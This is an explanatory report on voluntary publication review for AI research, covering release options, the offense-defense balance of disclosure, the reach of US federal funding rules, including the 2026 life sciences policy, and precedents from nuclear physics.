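# Voluntary publication review for privately funded AI research

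## What is publication review, and who funds AI research?

Publication review is an assessment that researchers or their institutions carry out before releasing research, to decide whether to publish it in full, in part, later, only to selected readers, or not at all. It can cover a paper, a method, code, a dataset and, in AI, sometimes a model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that anyone needs to run a copy of it. Unlike peer review, in which journals check whether a result is correct before accepting a paper, publication review is about what may happen if a correct result is available to everyone. The underlying worry is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an "information hazard", a risk that arises from spreading true information. Hagendorff (2019) applies the idea to AI in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*.

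The question comes up mostly with dual-use research, which is done for legitimate ends but has results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. Biologists, nuclear physicists and computer security researchers have long argued over how to handle it. In the United States, the government can make review a grant condition, a duty that researchers or institutions accept in return for public research money. Its life sciences policy of July 2026 is the latest example. A company that pays for its own research accepts no such duty. Without legislation, the remaining option is a voluntary scheme, a review arrangement that no law obliges anyone to enter or obey. How much this matters for AI depends on who does the research and who pays for it.

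### What a review can decide

A decision about release covers what to release, when, and to whom. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, call these content, timing and distribution. The possible outcomes of a review are different combinations of these three choices.

Full release means publishing everything at once, as the software company Salesforce did with a text-generating model in 2019. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, acknowledged that such models carried dangers but argued that researchers needed access to the tools to guard against those dangers, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Redaction means changing the content before publication. According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), security researchers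 often publish a proof of concept instead of a working exploit (code that breaks into a system), and AI groups sometimes publish source code without the settings that make it train well.

Delay means publishing later. For example, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor first and the public later, often after about a month. Staged release spreads publication over several steps, with time between them to watch for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions it held back at first. Managed access limits release to applicants whose identity and purpose have been checked. A University of Washington team came close to this with Grover, a model it built to write fake news so that others could study the threat. For some months researchers had to email the team for the weights of the larger versions, and then the team released them to everyone.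 Withholding means not publishing at all. A laboratory that works out a better centrifuge for enriching uranium might keep the design secret permanently.

There are many options between withholding research and releasing it in full. Hagendorff orders them from a bare idea through a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a ready-made product. Each step lowers the skill any reader needs to reproduce the result, so every redaction that slows a criminal also slows a student or a start-up.

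### Reviewing a result and testing a model

Publication review examines the knowledge in a piece of research, whereas the testing a company does before selling a model examines how the product behaves, for instance whether it will help a user write malicious code. The company uses the test results to decide whether to offer the product and with what safeguards. Often only one of the two applies. A paper describing a new training method may involve no model to test, and a company can sell access to a model through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model on the company's own servers, while publishing almost nothing about how it built the model.

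That second arrangement is now the most common. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API. They released 80 without training code and only four with open-source training code.

Testing and publication review do overlap for certain documents and files. Model weights are the clearest case, because releasing them both publishes a research result and releases a product, and nobody can recall the copies. A system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, while a technical report describes how the developer built and trained it. Both are publications that may draw on test results that are themselves hazardous. If testers have found a prompt that gets a model to give dangerous laboratory instructions, for example, someone has to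 decide how much of that finding to publish.

Sparse disclosure alone does not show that a company reviews its publications, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI finds that AI companies as a group became less transparent in the latest year, after becoming more transparent between 2023 and 2024. Neither finding shows whether companies withheld information for safety or for competitive reasons. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues observed that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so to protect intellectual property.

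### Who does the work, and who pays

Industry produced 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models of 2025 listed by the research group Epoch AI. Another five came from companies and universities working together, two from other bodies and one from academia alone. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Epoch AI picks models for technical advance, historical significance or citations, so Stanford HAI warns against reading the list as a census. The list also counts models rather than papers, and universities still write many papers, but industry clearly produces most of the most capable systems.

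The money points the same way.

| Measure | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US private investment in AI | 2025 | $285.9bn | Stanford HAI |
| Federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements | 2013–24 | $20.4bn | Stanford HAI |
| The same | 2024 | $5.9bn | Stanford HAI |

One year of private investment was thus about fourteen times what the federal government had awarded over twelve years, and nearly fifty times what it awarded in 2024.

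A narrower federal count makes the gap even wider. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the yearly budget report of the programme that coordinates federal computing research, puts research with AI as its main subject at $2.36 billion in fiscal year 2025. For 2026 the President requested $1.83 billion, a cut of more than a fifth. The total AI research request for 2026 in the same document is $2.8 billion. The difference is probably the "AI crosscut", NITRD's term for projects that involve AI but mainly focus on something else. Congress may provide different amounts from those requested for 2026.

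These comparisons are inexact, because investors' money pays for data centres and sales staff as well as research, and federal contracts buy services as well as science. But if only a tenth of the private money went on research (an illustration, not an estimate), that would still be almost five times the federal awards of 2024. Federal AI grants also come mostly from two agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation together supplied about four fifths of the grant money in 2024. A laboratory that never applies to either agency is not bound by the conditions attached to that money.

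Three kinds of organization do AI research, and they depend on public money to different degrees. Companies are funded by investment and revenue, and can build a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, without a federal grant. Independent non-profit labs may depend on philanthropists, public grants or both, so their legal form alone doesn't show whether they are privately funded. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, had one model on the 2025 list. Universities are the hardest to classify. In 2025 they produced five notable models jointly with industry and one on their own. A professor may run one project on a federal grant and the next on a gift from a company, with the same students and computers, so whether a grant condition covers a given paper can depend on which account paid for it.

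### The case for review, and the case against

An early call for such review in AI came from the February 2018 "Malicious Use" report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Its 26 authors included staff of OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several universities. They used the term "pre-publication risk assessment" for a check in which researchers first ask what dangers would follow if everyone had a given capability, then use the answer to decide how much of the work, if any, to release. They suggested that it might begin in computer security and adversarial machine learning (the study of how to fool AI systems).

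They proposed this as a subject for research, not as a rule, and acknowledged that it might be premature. They also listed sharing among trusted organisations, and central access, in which users get a capability without its technical details. They imagined a coordinating institution that would hold a paper back until defences were ready while its authors kept their claim to have been first, which matters because researchers get little credit for being second. They left open how researchers would come to adopt such a model "in the absence of regulation".

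One argument for review is that publication cannot be undone, while postponing it does little harm. A few months may be enough for the people at risk to prepare. A second argument is that if much more dangerous systems are coming, the field does better to work out its procedures on mild cases than to improvise on a severe one. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that this second argument depends on when one expects such systems. Someone who expects them only in the distant future has less reason to set up procedures now.

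One argument against review is the value of open science, which lets researchers build on each other's work, outsiders check it, and people far from the wealthy laboratories use it. Restriction gives more control to those who already hold the results. Laboratories can also use fears of misuse as an excuse when their real motive is competition, which Brundage and colleagues warned against even though they favoured exploring restriction. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets outsiders see what goes on inside a laboratory, which they need to hold it to account.

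Another objection is that restriction does not work. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version while OpenAI was still withholding its own, to show that a malicious actor could do the same. Their success is good evidence that a short paper and a modest budget were enough to rebuild GPT-2. It is weaker evidence about models that cost far more to train, and it does not show that the delay was worthless, since defenders can use the months before a copy appears.

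The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, holds that AI research should stay open and accessible to all. But it also holds that restricting access is prudent when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety.

### Whom does publication help?

Much of this dispute is about the factual question of whether publishing a given result helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe worked out what the answer depends on, starting from the point that publication matters only if it gives either side knowledge it would not have had anyway. Attackers gain little from a published result if they could have found it alone, cannot understand it, or lack the other resources needed to apply it. Publication most helps people who have enough skill to use the result but too little to discover it.

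Who benefits depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea helps strong teams that were close to having it themselves. Code helps weaker teams, because a strong team could write its own from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

Publication likewise gives defenders nothing if they already have the relevant insight, and a large social media company with hundreds of AI researchers is quite likely to find it unaided. A warning is more useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses than when there is one obvious way to abuse it. Knowledge of an attack also protects people only if a defence exists and someone can get it to everyone who needs it at a bearable cost.

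Nearly every factor favors disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. The custom in computer security is therefore to tell the vendor first and then the public.

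Other harms have no remedy comparable to a software patch. Some viruses resist vaccines, and HIV still has none, so instructions for making a dangerous pathogen may help an attacker for years before they help anyone else. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand worldwide. The imbalance between helping attackers and helping defenders is even greater for uranium enrichment, since a centrifuge blueprint brings a country closer to a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter.

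Shevlane and Dafoe place much of AI's misuse closer to the case of locks than to that of software, because AI systems imitate people and so exploit social habits. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no update can remove without also removing something useful. Automatic detection is of limited help. When the Grover team filtered the model's output through its own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring ordinary calls.

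They tentatively conclude that publication will be a net loss for security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion rests on analogy and a handful of incidents from before 2020, without measurements of harm after publication. It also leaves out accidents and, by design, every benefit of openness other than security, so a result could fail this test and still deserve publication. The framework is most useful for showing which facts a reviewer would need, and those facts differ from paper to paper. For example, a method for finding bugs in programs may be better grouped with software flaws, even though it is AI research.

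Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. This is a sound way to set a common norm, because otherwise every group can excuse itself by pointing to the next. But a laboratory in a voluntary scheme decides only for itself. If its rivals have not joined, they may publish anyway, and its restraint then delays publication only for a period it cannot control.

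## How far do federal funding rules reach?

Public funders can partly solve the problem of rivals who publish anyway by writing the same terms into every award, which binds many laboratories at once. But the US rules on hazardous research cover biology in far more detail than they cover AI.

### How a grant condition binds

A grant condition works much like a contract term. When a university applies for a federal grant, an official authorized to commit the university signs the application, certifying that its statements are true and that the university will follow the funder's rules. If the agency makes the award, it sends a notice listing the terms, and the university accepts them by drawing the money. The university, as well as the professor who leads the project, must therefore follow those terms.

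The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, makes compliance with its safety rules for genetic engineering a condition of funding for the institutions it supports. In August 2026, it proposed replacing these rules with a broader policy on research involving biohazards (NIH, 2026). Under the draft, each institution would have to submit a signed assurance that it will comply, which would give NIH a specific commitment to enforce. NIH would have to approve each assurance, which would last four years.

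An agency that finds a breach can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, or suspend or end the award. It can also start debarment proceedings, which can bar a person or organisation from receiving awards from any federal agency, usually for no more than three years. For a large university, the threat to its other grants matters more than the loss of one project.

A false certification can cost much more than the grant. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A recipient can break this law by requesting payment while hiding its breach of an important condition, even if all its expenses are real. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower inside the institution can bring the case and keep a share of the proceeds. The breach must also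 be material, meaning it would tend to influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a condition is not material merely because the government labels it so.

### The life sciences policy of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for an end to dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) carried out part of the order by issuing the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

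The policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research as research that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct agent. The consequences can include an information hazard, so a reviewer may consider harm from the spread of knowledge as well as from the escape of a virus. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the outcomes, but only after a special review to ensure the project stays outside the prohibited category.

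Review starts with the principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the proposed work meets either definition and attest to that decision in writing. If it might meet one, the investigator and an institutional review entity do an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before the application is submitted. The review entity is a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest in it. A designated official at the institution also certifies that the application is accurate.

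If an agency is considering funding a potentially dangerous project, the investigator and the committee prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must show how the researchers will change the experiments and what safeguards they will use to avoid prohibited work. It cannot authorize that work, even if the researchers would do it carefully.

The file then goes to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members will include officials and outside experts, in fields from microbiology and cybersecurity to ethics and law enforcement. AI isn't on the policy's list of fields, but the panel may add others. The panel should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, and the funding agency then makes the decision. Each year, the panel may also audit a random sample of up to a quarter of all negative attestations, to catch investigators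 who wrongly declared their work outside the definitions.

After the award, the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the committee, the institution's designated official and the agency within 24 hours.

A breach can lead to immediate loss of current funding and up to five years' ineligibility for federal life sciences money. Agencies may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the employer. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions, which is meant to make False Claims Act cases easier to bring. Under *Escobar*, a court would still look at whether the breach mattered to payment.

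These are heavy penalties for misapplying a definition that leaves much to judgement. The policy narrows "potential" somewhat by excluding outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. Still, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls on such research, as saying that the ways agencies could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the government intended to discourage infectious disease research generally. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined criteria for the prohibited category. Without them, cautious institutions have good reason to send far more work to review than policymakers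 may have wanted.

### What the policy requires on publication

The 2026 policy concentrates on whether experiments go ahead and has only a short paragraph on publication. Authors must describe their precautions, any limits on information that came with the funding, and the status of the institution's review, but only if a journal tells them to identify covered research in their cover letters. Journals themselves have no duty, though the government suggests that they "consider establishing review procedures" for potentially dangerous work and that editors "could consider" stricter review than ordinary peer review.

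The risk mitigation plan can restrict a paper more directly. It can include safeguards such as telling a journal's publisher about the work before submitting the manuscript, and other controls on sharing information. Once an agency makes the plan a condition of the award, the researchers have to follow it. An agency could therefore require publication review for a particular project, but only for potentially dangerous biology that it has agreed to fund.

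Under another, much broader sentence in the policy, funded institutions "will avoid public release of information" that compromises national security or the safety and security of life sciences research. The policy doesn't explain whether this covers scientific papers or only what institutions disclose about their oversight. If it covers papers, it could support a strict publication rule, but the rest of the document gives no procedure for one. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, favours the narrower reading by stating that the government does not intend the policy to impede researchers in conducting or publishing basic or applied research.

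### Whose research the policy covers

The 2026 policy binds investigators who receive or apply for federal life sciences funds, institutions that receive such funds, and the agencies that provide them. "Research institution" includes companies, partnerships and any other legal entity that does life sciences research. A company with a federal contract for vaccine research is therefore in much the same position as a university with a grant.

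An institution that accepts federal funding must evaluate all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year it must report to its main federal life sciences funder any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that has non-federal support. Agencies will treat these reports as confidential business information where appropriate. The government "strongly encourages" the institution to plan how to prevent and stop dangerous privately funded work, but the funding prohibition does not cover that work. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, also reads the policy as requiring oversight and reporting of privately funded work but not banning it.

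An institution with no federal funding has no duty under the policy to evaluate or report anything. If it does research the policy covers, the government strongly encourages it to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". The warning covers contracts in general, so it might worry a company that hopes to sell software to the government. But the policy gives officials no way to learn of the failure and no procedure for deciding the penalty.

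The wording leaves out some AI companies. A company that has a defence contract for language models but receives no federal life sciences funds is not on the list of bound entities. Read literally, the encouragement doesn't apply to it either, because that passage addresses institutions that "do not receive federal funding". Agencies could close this gap in their guidance, but only by extending the encouragement to such companies.

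The policy treats computational biology separately. Purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are research locations, institutions and people abroad that the government considers a security risk, and officials have not yet published the lists. Even when such an entity is involved, the policy prohibits only federal funding. If a proposal for federal money includes plans to make or modify an agent that came out of computational work, and the result would meet either definition, the full policy applies. Because the policy distinguishes designing an organism from making one, a paper can publish a dangerous design and still be permitted, even if a stranger could use the design in a laboratory.

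Under the White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences, its Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no power to approve, inspect or forbid anything, so Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates its powers by calling it "a new oversight body".

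In the policy's first footnote, the government acknowledges the larger gap, which is that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by all US entities requires "additional statutory action". An agency that refuses to fund research still needs a law to forbid others from funding it.

### How the 2024 policy differed

This policy replaced one that the United States Government (2024) issued in May 2024. The earlier policy covered dual-use research on specified agents and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which are pathogens that researchers have made more likely to cause a pandemic. It went further than its successor on AI and on sharing results, but most of those provisions were advisory.

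| Question | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which work needs review? | Work with specified kinds of agents and expected outcomes | Work with any biological agent that could bring about the listed outcomes and serious consequences |
| Private projects at a funded institution | Institution attests that it applies the same oversight, where the agency has authority to require this, and reports the number of studies | Institution evaluates all its life sciences work and reports potentially dangerous projects each year |
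| Institutions without federal life sciences money | Strong encouragement to set up oversight | Strong encouragement for those with no federal funding, plus a warning about future eligibility |
| Computational and AI work | Encouragement to review dual-use models, whoever pays | No prohibition unless an entity of concern is involved; an interagency group monitors the field |
| Communicating results | Researchers must do so responsibly and follow the mitigation plan | Researchers describe precautions if a journal asks, and follow any mitigation plan |
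| Penalties | Loss of current and future funding | The same, with ineligibility of up to five years and a False Claims Act clause |

Section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee research that could produce computational models, including AI models, that directly enable the design of a novel agent or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions would weigh the benefits against the risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and, where appropriate, plan how to share results and datasets responsibly. This was very close to publication review for one branch of AI research. The guidance applied regardless of funding source, but it was voluntary, so an institution could ignore it without breaching an award.

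Section 6.3 covered institutions that received no federal funds for life sciences research, which would have included the AI company with only a defence contract. The government strongly encouraged these institutions to adopt oversight and promised to consider other ways of promoting it. The 2024 policy also allowed that a committee might conclude that the only workable precaution was "not conducting or not communicating the research in question", in which case the institution could ask its federal funder for advice.

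There was little chance to see whether the 2024 policy's measures worked. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, Executive Order 14292 called for it to be revised or replaced. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules governed the affected research in the meantime.

### Where implementation stands

The order gave the White House 120 days, until early September 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The new policy came more than ten months late. In the meantime, NIH suspended funding and other support for much of the work in question. According to the University of Maine's guidance to researchers, NIH's June 2025 notice extended to unfunded collaborations and projects, so NIH was already using its position as a funder to influence work it did not directly pay for.

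As of early October 2026, the main deadlines in the new policy are still ahead. Agencies have until 18 October to set up the third-party review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and appoint the responsible official. They may need the guidance to know whether they need a committee. CITI Program points out that one part of the policy requires a committee only at institutions whose federally funded work has gain-of-function potential, while another requires one at any institution that receives federal life sciences funding.

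Under NIH's notice of 28 July 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous remain on hold. Agencies can begin to process them once the guidance and the review body are in place.

Work on privately funded research is further behind. Section 5 of Executive Order 14292 gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and carry out a strategy for dangerous gain-of-function research that receives no federal funding. It also directed them to propose legislation where existing powers fell short. More than eight months after that deadline, the government wrote in the footnote to its July policy that an interagency working group "will" explore regulatory, legislative and other actions, including for privately funded research. The footnote does not name the group's members or give a date for its proposals. Even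 a finished strategy might have little effect on AI publications, because the order concerns life sciences research.

### Is there a condition for AI research?

No federal grant condition appears to require publication review of AI research as such. The 2026 life sciences policy covers AI only when it contributes to biological work, and even then it mostly excludes computational research. NIH's draft biosafety policy applies to biomedical laboratory research that involves biohazards, so it would not cover a team that only trains models. A clause that the National Science Foundation wrote for cryptography grants in 1980 came closer to a security review of computer science, but it covered only that one field.

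Individual contracts can still restrict publication. A standard Defense Department clause requires contractors to get written approval before releasing unclassified information about their contract, except for results that the department has agreed to treat as fundamental research. An AI researcher may therefore need permission to publish under one defence contract but not another.

The exception comes from a policy that has favoured open publication since 1985. In the early 1980s, officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from American universities, and some wanted tighter control over unclassified science. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) largely rejected that approach. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition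 excludes proprietary research and industrial development, which companies ordinarily keep confidential.

Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency should classify the work, and should consider whether to do so before making the award. It may not restrict how researchers report unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001. Agencies have since required papers from federally funded research to be free to read, so ordinary grant conditions now favour wider access.

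NSDD-189 makes it hard to require review of results that are hazardous but unclassified, a category that would include most worrying AI papers. An agency would need a statute authorizing such a requirement, or the president would have to change the directive. The life sciences policies have a somewhat stronger legal basis, because Congress passed a law in 2022 on the oversight of federally funded pathogen research. It is less clear whether that law also supports limits on publishing. The directive leaves companies free to publish or keep secret the AI research they fund themselves.

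### Constitutional limits on conditions

An agency can decline to fund a paper, but the First Amendment limits what it can demand of researchers in return for funding. Two cases, neither about AI, show the difficulty.

In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), Stanford wanted an NIH contract for research on an artificial heart device. The contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary results. A federal official could then block the release if the results might harm the agency or lead to mistaken conclusions that threatened public health. Stanford refused the clause, and NIH gave the work to another university.

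Judge Harold Greene of the federal district court in Washington ruled for Stanford. The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, decided the same year. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop staff at federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. Greene found that case different because the doctors could still speak freely outside the funded project, while Stanford's researchers could not discuss the heart research even on their own time and with other money. He also found the grounds for blocking publication too vague. Researchers could not tell in advance which results an official might consider harmful, so the clause would discourage legitimate speech.

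The Supreme Court developed the distinction between a programme and its recipient in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). A law on overseas HIV funding required recipient organisations to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court voted six to two to strike down the requirement for the US organisations that had sued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress may decide which activities its money will support but may not use the money to control speech outside the programme.

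A federal funding condition on AI research would probably have the best chance in court if it covered only results from the funded project, gave specific grounds for withholding them and set a short deadline for the decision. A condition that made a university submit all its AI papers for approval, including those a company had paid for, would be much harder to defend. It would look like an attempt to buy control over private speech, and it could also raise the problem of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication.

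The duty to report privately funded biology under the 2026 policy is easier to defend, because a researcher can report a project and still publish the results. The sentence telling institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises security is more open to legal challenge, at least if agencies apply it to papers from private projects, because it has some of the vagueness that troubled Greene. But his district court ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the 2013 case was about requiring organisations to profess a belief. No court has decided how either case would apply to a review of hazardous research results.

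### One paper at four laboratories

Suppose four organizations each plan the same paper. At each one, a team has trained an AI model on a virus's genetic sequences, and the model proposes changes that might help the virus escape existing vaccines. The team has worked entirely on computers and wants to publish the paper, the code and the model's weights.

**A university with NIH grants.** If a technology company's gift paid for this project, the university must still evaluate it, because the 2026 policy covers all life sciences research at a funded institution and counts bioinformatics as life sciences. The investigator would probably conclude that the work is outside both definitions, since nobody has handled or made a biological agent. The authors can then publish everything, including the weights, without asking a federal official. If NIH had paid, the result would be much the same, except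 that the investigator would have attested to that conclusion when applying and the paper would have to be free to read.

If the team also wants to make and test the altered viruses, the source of the money matters much more. With NIH money, the researchers could not start until the project had passed through the university's committee and the third-party body, and NIH would refuse to fund the project if it met the definition of prohibited work. With the company's gift, the university would have to identify the project and report it in its annual return. The policy would encourage the university to stop dangerous work but would not directly forbid that work. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants might well stop it anyway to avoid a dispute with its main funder.

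**A company with one federal life sciences contract** has to evaluate the AI paper just as the university does, even if the contract is for an unrelated vaccine project in another building. It would probably also find nothing to report if the work was purely computational. But it would have to report making the viruses, even if it used its own money.

Five years without federal life sciences money could cripple a university department, but a company with large private revenues has less to lose and might let the contract end. It would still be liable for any false claims it had already made. The company might also try to keep the contract in a separate subsidiary, since the policy defines a research institution as a legal entity. Agencies have not yet explained whether they would then look at the parent company's research. The contract may also require approval before the company releases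 some information, but usually only information connected with the contract.

A laboratory that is funded by a philanthropist and takes no federal money has no federal duty to evaluate the paper, set up a committee or tell anyone about the model. Under the 2024 policy, the government would at least have encouraged it to consider how to share the model responsibly. The current encouragement applies to work within the policy's categories, which probably don't include a purely computational paper. The philanthropist can make review a condition of the gift and stop paying if the laboratory ignores it, but that would be a private agreement, and the donor would decide how strict it was.

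The warning about future eligibility could influence the laboratory if it plans to make the viruses and hopes to apply for a federal grant later. If one author does part of the project at a university with NIH grants, that university has to evaluate the research done there. The laboratory could still publish its own part.

**A company with no federal money** is in the same legal position as the philanthropic laboratory, but the warning about eligibility has little force if the company never plans to seek a grant. It can publish the model's weights on the day it finishes training, or keep the project secret to protect a product. If it makes the altered viruses, some statutes may apply regardless of who funds the work, including the Select Agent rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins. No federal funding rule requires anyone to review the computational paper before the company releases it.

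## What did voluntary review achieve in nuclear physics and cryptography?

A laboratory not bound by a statute or grant condition holds back a paper only if it chooses to. American nuclear physicists agreed to hold back papers in 1940, when the US government had put only $6,000 into uranium research. In 1981 a study group of academics, university administrators and an intelligence agency's top lawyer worked out a voluntary arrangement for reviewing papers on cryptography, the science of codes. These two cases are the closest precedents for reviewing research that the government cannot control through funding.

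### Szilard's appeal for silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, proposed secrecy before anyone had discovered nuclear fission. In 1933 he realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might release enormous energy. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists correctly thought the chain reaction he had in mind was unworkable, and they disliked secrecy in science.

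News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard raised the idea of secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group in Paris. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said he would send a cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

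The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. When the French article arrived, he said there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

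Szilard's friends then drew up a more practical plan and cabled it to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the journals could certify who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until they were sure no harm would follow. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. A rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, was also willing to help. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

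Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to the *Physical Review* having printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the pact. The two accounts are compatible, since that letter would have confirmed French doubts.

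A single refusal ended the plan, and physicists published freely for about another year, apart from a few who withheld papers on their own initiative. About a month after the first French article, the German physicist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German War Office about the latest work in nuclear physics. Even if Szilard had persuaded the physicists in Paris, he could have protected only the measurements needed to build a bomb. He could not have hidden the general danger, because, as *Nuclear Fission* (Badash et al., 1986) shows, it was already common knowledge that a bomb had come closer.

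### The uranium committee of 1940

At an April 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed instead that a committee control publication in all American scientific journals. His main concern was uranium, but the resulting Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest. Smyth names the mathematician Luther Eisenhart as its chairman, but Breit recalled Frank Jewett as chairman in *Gregory Breit*, his interview with Weart (1975).

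Breit chaired the subcommittee on uranium. He recalled giving it a title about isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and leaving Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him. The members had no official security clearance.

An editor who wasn't sure whether to print a paper on fission sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it to the whole subcommittee, which considered whether the journal should publish it. He then told the editor what they had decided. No law required the editor to ask for advice or to follow it.

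This was easier to organise than Szilard's pact, which needed the consent of every competent laboratory in four countries. Breit mostly needed the editors' consent, and nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office at the *Physical Review*. The war in Europe had also begun by then, so he had less trouble persuading people of the danger.

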